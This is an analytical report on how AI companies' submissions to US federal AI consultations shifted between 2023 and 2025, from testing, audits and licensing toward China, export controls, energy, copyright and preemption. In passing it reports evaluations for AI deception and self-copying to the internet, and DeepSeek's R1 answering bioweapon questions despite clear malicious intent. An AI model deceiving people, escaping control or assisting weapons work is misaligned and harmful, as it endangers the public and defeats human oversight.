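# The decline of safety content in AI companies' US policy submissions, 2023 to 2025

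## The US consultations of 2023 to 2025 and who answered them

US federal agencies often ask the public for written advice before setting policy on a new technology, and the companies that build the technology are among those who reply. Agencies held at least six such consultations on artificial intelligence (AI) between spring 2023 and autumn 2025. The seven companies covered here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google; Meta, the owner of Facebook; Microsoft; Amazon; and IBM. In 2023 the largest developers wrote about dangerous capabilities, audits and licences, but in 2025 most of them wrote about competition with China, energy, copyright and overriding state laws. They may have dropped safety as a subject, kept it but given national security as the reason, or been answering different questions from a new administration.

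### How a federal consultation works

An agency opens a consultation by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice lists questions, a deadline and usually a docket number, which identifies the public file of replies. Some agencies call the notice a request for information (RFI) and others a request for comment, but both work the same way. Anyone may reply, and a reply is called a submission, comment or filing.

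The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on those subjects, ran the first of the six consultations. It asked 34 questions about holding AI developers accountable, and respondents did not have to answer them all. *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023), a guide from the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), advised people to pick the questions closest to their own work. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), NTIA's account of the consultation, reports about 1,250 comments from individuals and about 175 from organisations. Companies and trade associations sent about 48 per cent of the organisations' comments, or roughly 84.

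At large companies, policy staff write the submission, as OpenAI's did in 2025, according to Tech Brew's *Everybody has opinions on Trump's forthcoming AI Action Plan*. At a small company, the chief executive may write it. Torres's *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI Respond to Biden's Call for AI Accountability* describes a one-page note from the head of Splyt, a transport marketplace. The submission goes out in the company's name either way, and NTIA asked for a signature from the filing party or its legal representative.

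A submission is good evidence of what a company asks the government to do, because it is dated and public, it goes to officials who are about to draft a policy, and the company has chosen what to include and leave out. It is weaker evidence of what the company's leaders believe, and weaker still of how the company behaves.

Filing a comment also does not prove influence. CAIDP told commenters that they could expect a "reasoned response" from the agency. *Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025) found no such response in a later NTIA consultation, on open AI models. The agency asked some 52 questions, most people answered one or two, and the final report of July 2024 gave no details of the public response. NTIA made a more visible effort in its first consultation. According to Goodman, an employee read every comment, and one chapter of the resulting report covers the points on which commenters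 broadly agreed. Aaronson also found that most respondents who gave their names had a direct stake in the outcome, as AI developers do.

Companies also file through trade associations, which represent many members at once. Communications Daily's *NTIA Fields Recommendations for New AI Liability Framework* (2024) reported that, in the consultation on open models, the Information Technology Industry Council made the same argument as Google, that developers should not bear sole responsibility for the risks. A company that did not submit its own filing may still have contributed to an association's.

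### Six consultations, seven companies

The table lists the six consultations in order. Dates run from publication of the notice to the deadline. A company in the last column may well have responded, but the agency lists and press accounts used for the table do not show that it did.

| Open for comment | Agency | Subject | Comments | Confirmed respondents | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
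| 13 April to 12 June 2023 | NTIA | Audits and other checks that would show AI systems to be trustworthy | about 1,447 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft | Meta, Amazon, IBM |
| 26 May to 7 July 2023 | OSTP | Priorities for a national AI strategy | unconfirmed | none | all seven |
| 21 December 2023 to 2 February 2024 | NIST | How to carry out its tasks under President Biden's executive order | 242 entries | all seven | none |
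| 26 February to 27 March 2024 | NTIA | Benefits and risks of models whose weights anyone can obtain | 332 | Google, Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, IBM |
| 6 February to 15 March 2025 | OSTP | Priority actions for an AI Action Plan | 10,068 published | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | IBM |
| Autumn 2025 (exact dates unconfirmed) | OSTP | Regulations that hinder AI | unconfirmed | none | all seven |

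In an April 2023 notice, NTIA asked how to assure outsiders that AI systems are "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy". NTIA (2023) later counted roughly 1,447 comments. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA's Call For Accountability* confirms that these four companies commented and summarises their letters. Readers can check whether Meta, Amazon and IBM also commented in the index of commenters that NTIA placed in the docket.

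The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) opened a consultation while NTIA's was still running. OSTP's *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) invited comments for a strategy that would "harness the benefits and mitigate the risks of AI". It is unclear which of the seven companies replied to this request or to OSTP's consultation of autumn 2025. The 2025 gap is more serious, because filings from that autumn would show whether the pattern of March 2025 lasted.

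The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for measurement and technical standards, provides the firmest evidence in the series. NIST (2023) asked for help with several duties the president had just given it, including guidelines for red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. NIST later published a list of everyone who responded, with dates. IBM filed on 1 February 2024, and the other six companies filed the next day, the deadline.

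NTIA's second consultation concerned model weights, the numerical parameters that determine what a model produces from a given input. A developer cannot take weights back after publishing them, and NTIA asked what policy should follow from that in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA reported 332 comments, while Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives 362.

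The best record of responses to the Action Plan consultation is NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, a page kept by the federal office that coordinates networking and information technology research. The office published 10,068 responses after removing duplicates and off-topic entries. The count soon after the deadline was 8,755, according to the law firm Mintz's *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan*. Outsiders could read only what respondents published themselves until the government released the whole set on 24 April 2025. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* names six of the seven companies as respondents, and Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) had already reviewed the filings of four of them in March.

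A before-and-after comparison is soundest for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which each have confirmed filings to NTIA in June 2023 and to OSTP in March 2025. The earliest confirmed filing in the table for both Meta and Amazon is to NIST in February 2024. That is a poorer baseline because NIST was asking how to carry out tasks the president had already set, so companies had less occasion to propose new laws. IBM's only confirmed filing in the table is the one to NIST.

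### The change of administration

The first four consultations took place under President Joe Biden and the last two under President Donald Trump. Biden's officials treated AI risk as a large part of their job. In July 2023 they obtained voluntary promises from leading developers on testing and transparency. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. It covered large-scale dangers as well as civil rights, privacy, workers, competition and other subjects. The order led directly to two of the six consultations, NTIA's on open weights and NIST's.

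Trump revoked the order within days of returning to office in January 2025. On 23 January he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. According to Mintz, the new order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave the president's advisers 180 days to write an Action Plan to that end. OSTP opened its consultation on the plan two weeks after the signing. The plan was meant to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" off private companies, according to NITRD's page. The topics in the notice included data centres, chips and procurement, whereas NTIA had asked about audits and licensing in 2023.

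Vice President JD Vance then spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, while the consultation was open. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) quotes him criticising "hand-wringing about safety" and warning that restrictions would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". The United States declined to sign the summit's statement. A company that filed in mid-March 2025 could easily have known the views of its White House readers before writing its submission.

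Kraus also argues that some Republicans hear "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Senator Ted Cruz complained in April 2025 of "so-called 'safety' standards" that he linked to censorship over race and gender. If the companies' policy staff expected that reaction, they had a reason to avoid the word "safety" even where they still wanted safety policies.

The new administration was probably not the only cause, though. Kraus points to France, which joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 to resist European rules on general-purpose AI, about a year before Trump won the election. He also lists industry pressure among the causes of the wider retreat from safety, so companies may also have influenced governments. All four earlier consultations came before the change of president and both 2025 consultations came after it, so a simple comparison of the filings from the two periods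 cannot show whether a company changed its views or only tailored its submission to the new administration.

### What counts as safety content

"Safety" is a loose term in these documents. In 2023, NTIA's idea of trustworthy AI included privacy, fairness and explainability as well as safety and security, and a company could write many pages on accountability without mentioning a severe danger. Here, "safety content" means only text on catastrophic risk, model evaluations or oversight of developers. A filing can discuss one of these at length and omit another, so the three need separate counts before they are combined.

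Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm from AI, for example through help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over AI systems. According to Torres's paraphrase, OpenAI told NTIA in 2023 that highly capable foundation models have potentially harmful capabilities as well as beneficial ones. (A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.) This is a marginal example of discussing catastrophic risk because the paraphrase doesn't indicate how large the harm might be, as a sentence about engineered pathogens would.

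Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. The most important kind is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. For example, Anthropic recommended in its 2023 letter standard evaluations of capabilities with a focus on risks such as deception and autonomy, according to Search Engine Journal.

Oversight means outside checks on developers: audits, registration, licensing, duties to report, and testing by the government. It includes Microsoft's proposal to NTIA to require licences for foundation models and for the providers of their computing infrastructure. In a letter the same month, Google suggested independent risk assessments for companies that deploy high-risk AI systems. This is harder to classify because it puts the duty on the user of a model at least as much as on its maker. Many oversight proposals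 apply only to frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time.

The submissions are hard to compare because they differ in length. By Torres's count, Google sent NTIA 33 pages in 2023, Microsoft 16 and OpenAI six. OpenAI's 2025 submission was 15 pages long, according to Tech Brew. One page on licensing would be a sixth of OpenAI's 2023 submission and a fifteenth of its 2025 submission. The useful measure is therefore the share of text, which is the length of the passages on one subject divided by the length of the whole submission.

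Preemption is federal law overriding state law on the same subject. OpenAI and Google both asked for it in March 2025. Recasting means keeping a proposal but changing the reason given for it. For example, a company has recast its proposal if it wanted the government to test frontier models in 2023 because the models might be dangerous, and wanted the same tests in 2025 because the country had to stay ahead of China. If the company no longer asks for the tests in 2025, it has dropped the proposal, even if it often mentions national security.

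## How much of the text was about safety

No published study appears to have measured how much these companies wrote about safety in both 2023 and 2025. Several writers have analyzed comments from the 2025 Action Plan consultation. A journalist counted one word, a Harvard team used a language model to sort the comments by outlook, and a think tank catalogued the recommendations. Their figures cover only 2025, so they cannot show a decline by themselves. A direct count of safety content in four filings, two from each year, shows a steep decline.

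### Counting one word

Within days of the March 2025 deadline, Platformer's newsletter column *America crafts an AI action plan* reported that the word "safety" appeared once each in OpenAI's and Google's submissions and never in Meta's. In Anthropic's, it appeared only in connection with the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that had signed testing agreements with AI developers. The column took this as a sign that the companies had heard Vance's complaint about "hand-wringing".

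The count is slightly off for OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) used the word three times, once in the name of the institute. The other two are in one item on trade diplomacy, which asked US officials to represent American companies in "safety and security standards bodies" and to urge "pro-growth safety and security policies" on foreign regulators. None of the three describes a danger from AI, so the correction barely weakens Platformer's point.

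Anthropic (2025) also used the word "safety" three times. Two uses are in the names of government institutes, and the third is in a footnote, in the title of the *International AI Safety Report*. The word does not appear in the first nine of the 12 pages of Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). If Platformer correctly counted one use, it is in the last three pages, which deal with international policy.

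In those nine pages, Google mentioned some dangers that a search for "safety" misses. It proposed standards to address "potential national security risks of frontier AI systems", and it wanted national laboratories to study chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

Platformer gave no figures for 2023, but OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) contains "safety" nine times in a text less than half as long as the 2025 one. OpenAI therefore used the word about seven times as often in 2023 as in 2025, relative to the length of the text. Even in 2023, the word seldom meant protection from disaster. Two of the nine uses are in the phrase "trust and safety", the industry's name for policing abusive content and behaviour. Only one, a reference to "public safety", concerns harm to the population at large.

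The change at Anthropic is larger. Its 2023 letter to NTIA, *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, uses "safety" more than 30 times. Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic's uses of "national security" rose from three to more than 20, although the 2025 text is only about half as long. This could reflect a change in the company's proposals or only in its vocabulary.

### The Harvard classification

*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), the largest study of the 2025 comments, looked at outlook instead of vocabulary. It used a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, to record who had sent each of the 10,068 comments that NITRD had published and to give each comment up to two of six labels, which the study calls "worldviews". The study is a Harvard Kennedy School working paper that had not gone through formal review. Its lead author is a former IBM executive, and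 IBM is one of the companies the study classifies.

Two of the six labels matter most here. A "Safety Advocate" gives priority to "long-term and catastrophic risks from advanced AI", and a "National Security Hawk" treats AI as a strategic asset in competition between countries. The other four are:

- "Accelerationist", for those who want speed and little regulation
- "Responsible AI Advocate", for those who stress fairness, accountability and transparency
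- "Open AI Innovator", for supporters of openly shared models and data
- "Public Interest AI", for those concerned with rights and inclusion

The team first gave the same task to two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and compared their answers. The models agreed on the type of institution about 99 per cent of the time and on worldview about 85 per cent. The team chose Gemini for the full run because it was much cheaper, then added rules and counterexamples to the prompt to reduce confusion between overlapping labels.

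The 85 per cent agreement was therefore measured with an earlier prompt than the one used for the results, and the paper gives no figure for the final version. Agreement is also a weak test of accuracy, since two models can make the same mistake. If the models disagreed on the large companies as often as on the other comments, the other model would have labelled two or three of the 16 differently. The researchers corrected a few errors by hand, including one where Gemini had attributed a Microsoft engineer's personal comment to the company.

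The model discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or vague, which left 9,583. Of these, 9,318 came from the study's very broad "civil society" category, which includes private individuals, universities, trade associations and companies outside technology. Another 249 came from smaller technology firms and venture capital investors. Only 16 came from "Big Tech", which includes the seven companies covered here and nine others: Intel, Qualcomm, Cisco, Dell, Adobe, Salesforce, Verizon, Uber and Lockheed Martin. Carvão and colleagues quote IBM's filing by page number, which removes the doubt about IBM in the table of consultations above and confirms that all seven companies replied to the Action Plan request.

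The study's conclusions about large companies thus depend on 16 documents and at most 32 labels, not on the full dataset. The authors read all 16 themselves, though, as part of a closer review of 45 submissions. They concluded that advocacy for safety was "largely absent" from the industry and called Anthropic a notable exception. They described OpenAI, Meta and Amazon as accelerationist, and Microsoft and IBM as responsible AI advocates.

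Intel is the only other large company the study discusses as a safety advocate, based on its support for security features built into chips, which protect data while a computer is processing it. These features have little to do with catastrophic risk, so Anthropic is even more of an exception than the study suggests. Readers can check the label on a particular filing by downloading the full set from Harvard Dataverse, a public archive.

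The paper says that Anthropic advocated mandatory evaluations, but Anthropic wanted developers to be required to test their systems only if there was evidence of critical national security risks. It said the government first needed the means to gather that evidence. The paper also quotes a warning that the theft of one model could "collapse the export control regime", but Anthropic's published text uses the milder phrase "significantly harm".

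The study has no 2023 baseline, which is its main weakness as evidence of a decline. Even if few companies were safety advocates in 2025, the same may have been true in 2023. The label is also narrow, because the prompt ties it to long-term and catastrophic risks. OpenAI's 2023 letter is mostly about testing, documentation and accountability, so it could well have been labelled a "Responsible AI Advocate" under the same prompt. Comparing the labels for both years might then have shown no move away from safety advocacy at OpenAI, even though the company had stopped asking for licences.

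The prompt also makes recasting hard to detect. Under its rules, the model had to choose "National Security Hawk" for any comment that stressed American leadership in international competition, including talk of a global AI race, export controls or technological dominance. The model was not to label such comments as responsible AI "even if they mention risk governance or accountability", unless they clearly focused on fairness or ethics. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all wrote about international competition in AI, so these rules made the national security label more likely for all four.

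The prompt would have put a filing that reframed a proposal for outside testing in the same category as one that asked only for export controls. The second label partly fixes this, since a comment could be both hawkish and concerned with safety, and the paper does discuss Anthropic under both headings. But a label records only that a theme was prominent, not whether it took up two paragraphs or ten pages.

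### What other organisations asked for

Data from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a technology policy think tank, help show whether safety was an unusual subject to raise in this consultation. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) covers 721 submissions from organisations and excludes comments from individuals, which made up about 93 per cent of the total. IFP used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from these submissions and tagged each with one or more of 20 topics.

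One topic, "evidence of risks", covered standard tests for dangerous models, third-party audits, incident reports and a government centre for evaluations, so it is close to the definition of evaluations and oversight used here. IFP found 605 recommendations on this topic, or about one in eight, compared with 1,129 on infrastructure and 194 on export controls. Many organisations evidently felt able to tell the Trump administration to gather evidence about the dangers of AI.

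The leading developers were less inclined to do so. IFP found that they focused more than other organisations on global engagement, infrastructure and deregulation, and avoided "ethics, civil rights, and evidence of risks". This is evidence that the government's choice of topics cannot fully explain the companies' silence. But the finding is a group average, and the group presumably includes Anthropic, whose first recommendation was government testing. The article doesn't break down the results by company and, like the Harvard study, doesn't cover 2023.

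Two broader reviews found that safety was still present in the consultation as a whole. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, read comments from about 755 organisations and found them split between those that wanted faster innovation and those that wanted more federal guardrails. Many asked for limits on high-risk uses, and even some that shared the administration's priorities saw a need for guardrails. American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* lists "safety and security" among the themes organisations shared. Both reviews describe themes without counting them, so they don't show how much any one company wrote about safety.

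### Four filings, paragraph by paragraph

The table below is an original count comparing what OpenAI and Anthropic sent to NTIA in June 2023 with what they sent to OSTP in March 2025. Each paragraph or bulleted item is assigned to one main subject. The count excludes letterheads, headings, footnotes and the NTIA questions that Anthropic copied into its letter. Shares of text are measured in characters rather than words because many words run together in the file of Anthropic's 2023 letter.

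All figures are approximate percentages. A range shows how much a share changes depending on how borderline paragraphs are classified. Testing for national security has its own row so readers can count it as safety or leave it out.

| Main subject | OpenAI 2023 | OpenAI 2025 | Anthropic 2023 | Anthropic 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 2 | 0 | 1–2 | 2–5 |
| Evaluations and oversight | 55–60 | 0 | 70–75 | 3–4 |
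| Testing for national security | 0 | 3–4 | 0 | 10–13 |
| China and export controls | 0 | 25–28 | 0 | 14–15 |
| Energy and data centres | 0 | 11 | 0 | 10–11 |
| Copyright and ownership of AI output | 0 | 14–15 | 4 | 0 |
| Preemption | 0 | 6–8 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 38–43 | 34–41 | 19–25 | 54–57 |
| **Safety, with national security testing** | 57–62 | 3–4 | 71–77 | 19–20 |
| **Safety, without it** | 57–62 | 0 | 71–77 | 5–9 |

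OpenAI's safety content fell from more than half of its text to almost nothing. Whether national security testing counts as safety content barely changes the result, because OpenAI wrote so little about it. OpenAI discussed this testing in its section on preemption, where it proposed a voluntary arrangement in which companies could have their models tested at secure federal sites, while the government checked foreign models for hidden weaknesses and helped write technical standards.

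The choice matters more for Anthropic. Safety content makes up about a fifth of its 2025 filing if government tests for national security risks count, and less than a tenth if they do not. A good argument for counting them is that government testing is a form of oversight whatever reason the company gives for it. The counterargument is that the tests Anthropic described in 2025 cover a narrower set of dangers than those in its 2023 letter, which also covered social bias and deception by AI systems. Either way, the share fell by at least 50 percentage points.

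The safety text itself shrank, so its share did not fall merely because the companies added other material. OpenAI's went from roughly 8,000 characters to little more than 1,000, although its 2025 filing is about two and a half times as long as its 2023 letter. Anthropic's went from more than 30,000 characters to about 4,000, in a filing half as long as the earlier one.

Some paragraphs were hard to classify. About 12 per cent of OpenAI's 2023 letter was about system cards, the documents it publishes with new systems to describe their performance, risks and safeguards. The table includes them in evaluations and oversight, although a company's own description of its product is arguably not an outside check. Without system cards, the share for evaluations and oversight would be between 43 and 48 per cent.

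About 6 per cent of Anthropic's 2023 letter is on interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. This is counted under "other" because most of it is about funding research. Counting it as safety would make the 2023 share even larger. The company's 2025 filing devotes 11 or 12 per cent to protecting AI laboratories from spies and thieves, which is also counted under "other". One could argue that this is safety content, since a thief would gain whatever dangerous abilities the stolen model had. Including it would raise Anthropic's 2025 safety share to about 30 per cent, still less than half the 2023 figure.

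The count can also miss short remarks about safety in paragraphs on other subjects. In 2025, for example, OpenAI supported "common-sense technical standards that help keep AI safe for everyone" in an item about the freedom of developers and users, so the remark was counted under "other". Such remarks are too few and too short to change the overall result.

Competition with China is the largest new subject in OpenAI's text. Neither company named China in 2023. In 2025, competition with China was the main subject of at least a quarter of OpenAI's filing, mostly in connection with export controls, and OpenAI also used it to support its requests on copyright and state law. Anthropic gave export controls about as much space as government testing. It did not devote a paragraph to copyright or preemption in 2025, so the two companies did not switch to the same subjects.

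The "Other" category remains large in 2025 because both companies wrote at length about topics outside the main categories. OpenAI devoted about 12 per cent of its text to urging federal agencies to adopt AI and another 10 per cent to human invention and the falling cost of AI. Anthropic gave similar space to government purchasing and to measuring AI's effects on the economy.

### How large the 2023 baseline was

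The high 2023 shares consist almost entirely of text about tests and outside checks. About a fifth of OpenAI's letter describes evaluations, including red-teaming, and slightly more than a fifth covers independent assessments, registration and licensing. The rest of its safety content is text on system cards and a few paragraphs on the scope of regulation. Another 9 per cent of the letter explains the company's usage rules, such as when it warns, suspends or bans people who misuse its products. Those rules are under "other" in the table because they constrain customers, not the developer. Anthropic's letter is harder to divide this way because many of its paragraphs propose both a test and a legal duty to run it.

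Catastrophic risk was a tiny part of both letters. OpenAI gave it one paragraph of about 330 characters, writing that the "scale and severity" of the risks would grow with the models' capabilities, especially if a malicious person directed a model or if the model was "not properly aligned with human values". OpenAI did not say what the worst outcome might be. The automated tests it described checked for erotic, hateful and self-harm-related content, which are real problems for a consumer product but far from catastrophic.

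A broader definition of safety content raises the share to about 18 per cent. It adds OpenAI's paragraph on dangerous-capability evaluations and its whole section on registration and licensing, which OpenAI justified by citing possible "significant risks to public safety". Even so, most of OpenAI's 2023 letter described how a responsible company tests and documents its products, which was close to what NTIA had asked about.

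Anthropic was more specific in 2023, but just as brief. In one paragraph, it suggested testing whether a model could change people's beliefs, copy itself to the internet and earn money, design weapons or launch cyberattacks. The phrase "existential risks" appears once, in a description of the work of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested Anthropic's models. The rest of the safety content is about how to build good evaluations, who should carry them out and what the government should learn from them.

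Text about catastrophic risk therefore could not have fallen far. OpenAI's submissions went from one paragraph on it to none. The closest reference in the 2025 filing is a parenthetical, "cyber, CBRN", in an item about sharing classified intelligence with AI companies.

Anthropic's share did not fall and may have risen. The company told OSTP that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model, had become better at helping with some aspects of biological weapons development. It also reported that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had answered most of Anthropic's questions about turning biology into weapons, even when the malicious intent was clear. The table gives a range of 2 to 5 per cent because the passage about R1 could count either as catastrophic risk or as an argument for government testing. Neither company's 2023 letter had mentioned biological weapons.

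## OpenAI: from licensing to the "freedom to innovate"

OpenAI sent federal agencies at least five submissions on general AI policy between June 2023 and October 2025. In the first, it supported licences for the most capable future models. By March 2024, ten months before President Trump took office, it was recommending many of the same precautions without the licence. In 2025 it wrote mainly about competition with China, copyright, electricity and government contracts. Its response to NTIA's 2024 request on open model weights and its October 2025 submission to OSTP fill two gaps in the table of consultations above.

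### June 2023: licences for future models

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called for licensing before the company did so in a submission. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, he proposed a US or global agency, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* (2025) reports that his "number one" recommendation for making AI safe was an agency to license the technology. Less than four weeks after the hearing, OpenAI told NTIA that it supported registration and licensing for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models".

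Under the registration proposal, developers would tell the government about any training run they expected to produce a highly capable model, so that officials could anticipate such models and design better rules. Developers might also need a licence to create a model "likely to prove more capable than models previously shown to be safe". This threshold would rise over time, because once developers showed a model to be safe, they could build others up to that level of capability without a licence.

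To hold a licence, a company might have to assess a model's risks before release and adopt state-of-the-art security and safeguards. OpenAI suggested licensing computing providers as well, to help with enforcement. Its own models needed an unusual amount of computing power, and it considered such heavy use a promising basis for deciding which developers should have extra duties.

OpenAI compared this system to the licensing of airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks, but said only that developers "could" need a licence and that registration "could be appropriate to consider". It endorsed no particular bill. Its proposal covered only models that did not exist yet, so GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, would probably have needed no licence.

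OpenAI also told NTIA that it was building dangerous-capability evaluations, from simple automated tests to long examinations by human experts. It called them "an increasingly important building block" for governing frontier AI, but did not list the capabilities it was testing for or give any results. It also did not ask the government to require the tests, except perhaps as part of a licence.

OpenAI was least definite about outside assessors, although audits were the main subject of the consultation. It was already giving outside experts early access to its models, but it chose them itself. It said that truly independent assessments would still require working out how to select assessors with the right expertise and incentives, what standard they should apply, and how to deal with a system that changes after they have examined it. It answered none of these questions and said only that it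 was considering its own approach.

The 2023 letter doesn't mention China, copyright or preemption. OpenAI addressed copyright in a separate consultation, which the U.S. Copyright Office opened that August with its notice *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023). OpenAI and five other AI companies replied that training on copyrighted text and images without permission is legal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top AI Firms Tell Copyright Office Model Training is Fair Use* (2023). In December, the Association of American Publishers objected in its *Reply Comments* (2023) to what it called "flawed and inaccurate assertions" by some technology companies. OpenAI was still discussing the subject with the Copyright Office the following May, according to its *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting Regarding Copyright Office Artificial Intelligence Study* (2024).

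### Early 2024: the same precautions without the licence

OpenAI's two submissions of early 2024 are more specific about danger than the 2023 letter. *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) describes an experiment on whether GPT-4 helps people find information about creating biological threats. The participants were biology experts and students. OpenAI randomly assigned half of them to a control group, which could use the internet, databases and their own knowledge. The other half could also use GPT-4. Outside biosecurity specialists helped design the tasks and grade the answers.

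OpenAI reported that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", which was too small to be conclusive. It added that nobody yet knew how much more access to information it would take to make a biological attack significantly more likely. It advised NIST to compare AI with what people can already do without it, and to consider the high cost of such trials when writing standards. It also warned that red-teaming alone can't show how likely or severe a harm is.

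Less than eight weeks later, OpenAI (2024) told NTIA that the same study had found "no significant marginal risk". That is a more reassuring summary of a result OpenAI had described to NIST as inconclusive.

Neither OpenAI's NIST submission nor its NTIA submission mentions licensing. The omission is more significant in the NTIA submission, because NTIA was asking for policy advice, whereas NIST writes standards and does not license anyone. OpenAI told NTIA that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more should assess the potential for catastrophic risk and, if the risk was high, put safeguards in place before release, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. OpenAI would have exempted cheaper models, because they seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe and an assessment could use up much of a small developer's budget.

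For open models, OpenAI wanted testers to modify the model as a malicious user might, since anyone who has the weights can retrain it and often remove its safeguards. If a future open model proved dangerous, society would have to prepare for its release. OpenAI suggested giving early access to operators of critical infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and improving public health systems' ability to detect new diseases.

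The company also described its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that rates each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It promised not to deploy a model rated high or critical unless safeguards reduced the risk to medium. In 2023, it had also suggested risk assessment and safeguards before release as conditions for a licence. In 2024, however, there was no agency that could refuse a licence. OpenAI instead supported the "voluntary innovation-friendly and science-first approach" of the US AI Safety Institute, and asked the government to convene experts and build facilities for testing.

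OpenAI had therefore stopped asking for licences in its submissions while Biden was still president. It may still have favoured them, since NTIA asked about open weights and not about frontier models in general, but it didn't take a good opportunity to repeat the proposal.

### March 2025: five strategies

The March 2025 submission to OSTP came from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. It opens with quotations from Trump's executive order and Vance's Paris speech. OpenAI said it was approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI at least as capable as a person, and that Americans should be free to benefit from it. The company wanted to protect that freedom from both autocratic governments and "layers of laws and bureaucracy". The submission linked greater capability to productivity and prosperity, whereas OpenAI had linked it to greater risk in 2023.

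OpenAI grouped its proposals into five strategies:

- **Regulation.** Companies would work with the federal government voluntarily and get relief from state AI laws in return.
- **Export controls.** The government would keep the three tiers of countries in Biden's "diffusion rule" on exports of AI chips and model weights. It would move more countries into the top tier and lift the caps on how much computing power each country could buy. China would stay in the bottom tier.
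- **Copyright.** The government would preserve AI developers' ability to train on copyrighted material.
- **Infrastructure.** Congress would pass a National Transmission Highway Act for power lines, fibre and gas pipelines. Special zones would speed up permits for power plants, and public money would help to finance data centres.
- **Government adoption.** Federal agencies would approve and buy AI tools faster, and would pay for models trained on classified data.

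The export proposal was soon out of date. Senator Ted Cruz told a hearing on 8 May 2025 that Trump planned to rescind the diffusion rule, according to the transcript published by Lima-Strong (2025). The submission's clearest new legal duty for AI companies is in the infrastructure strategy, which would require them to provide computing power to public universities. The summary on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2025) presents all five strategies without mentioning any danger from AI.

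### Copyright and the race with China

OpenAI argued that AI training is covered by fair use, a doctrine in American law that allows people to use copyrighted works without permission in some circumstances. It said that models learn patterns from existing works and do not reproduce them for the public or reduce their commercial value. It also argued that Chinese developers would use copyrighted data in any case, and that DeepSeek had shown that America's lead was narrow. If American firms lost access to data that their Chinese competitors could still use, OpenAI said, "the race for AI is effectively over".

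Lehane defended this position later that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Chris Lehane* (2025). When the interviewer pressed him on whether OpenAI trained on copyrighted material, he turned to competition with China and called it "a bit of a zero-sum game".

OpenAI's requests were milder than its warning. It asked the government to discourage other countries from imposing their copyright rules on American firms, assess how much data those firms could use, release more government data, and to monitor domestic lawsuits and intervene where necessary. None of these four requests was for a new law, though OpenAI complained that no US statute clearly protects AI training, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company wanted a clear copyright exemption for it.

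Critics thought OpenAI was exaggerating. *OpenAI declares AI race “over” if training on copyrighted works isn’t fair*, an Ars Technica article reposted by Basic Income Today, said that OpenAI treated getting as much data as possible as the only path to AI leadership. OpenAI's own submission supports this criticism, since it says that models also improve with more computing power, both in training and when they answer questions. Altman later told the Senate that data is one of three essential inputs, along with computing power and algorithms. A shortage of data would therefore hurt American firms, but they might make up for some of it in other ways.

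OpenAI also wrote that China "already likely has access to all the same data", yet it judged DeepSeek's R1 to be at best equal to several American models. So unrestricted data had not been enough to put China ahead. This is only partial evidence against OpenAI's argument, because American firms were also training on copyrighted works while the lawsuits continued, and there had not yet been a race in which only one side could use those works.

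OpenAI's argument also omits the option of paying for data. The company already had licensing agreements with the Associated Press, Axel Springer and Axios itself, as Axios noted in its report on Lehane. If American companies lost in court, they could still buy some of the data. At the May hearing, Senator Brian Schatz said that AI companies seemed to want "to pay as little as possible for these inputs". Buying the rights to every work in a large training set may be impractical, so losing in court could still put American companies at a disadvantage. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article, also treats the rivalry with China as a reason the copyright lawsuits matter so much. OpenAI's evidence supports the claim that restrictions would slow American companies down, but not the claim that they would end the race.

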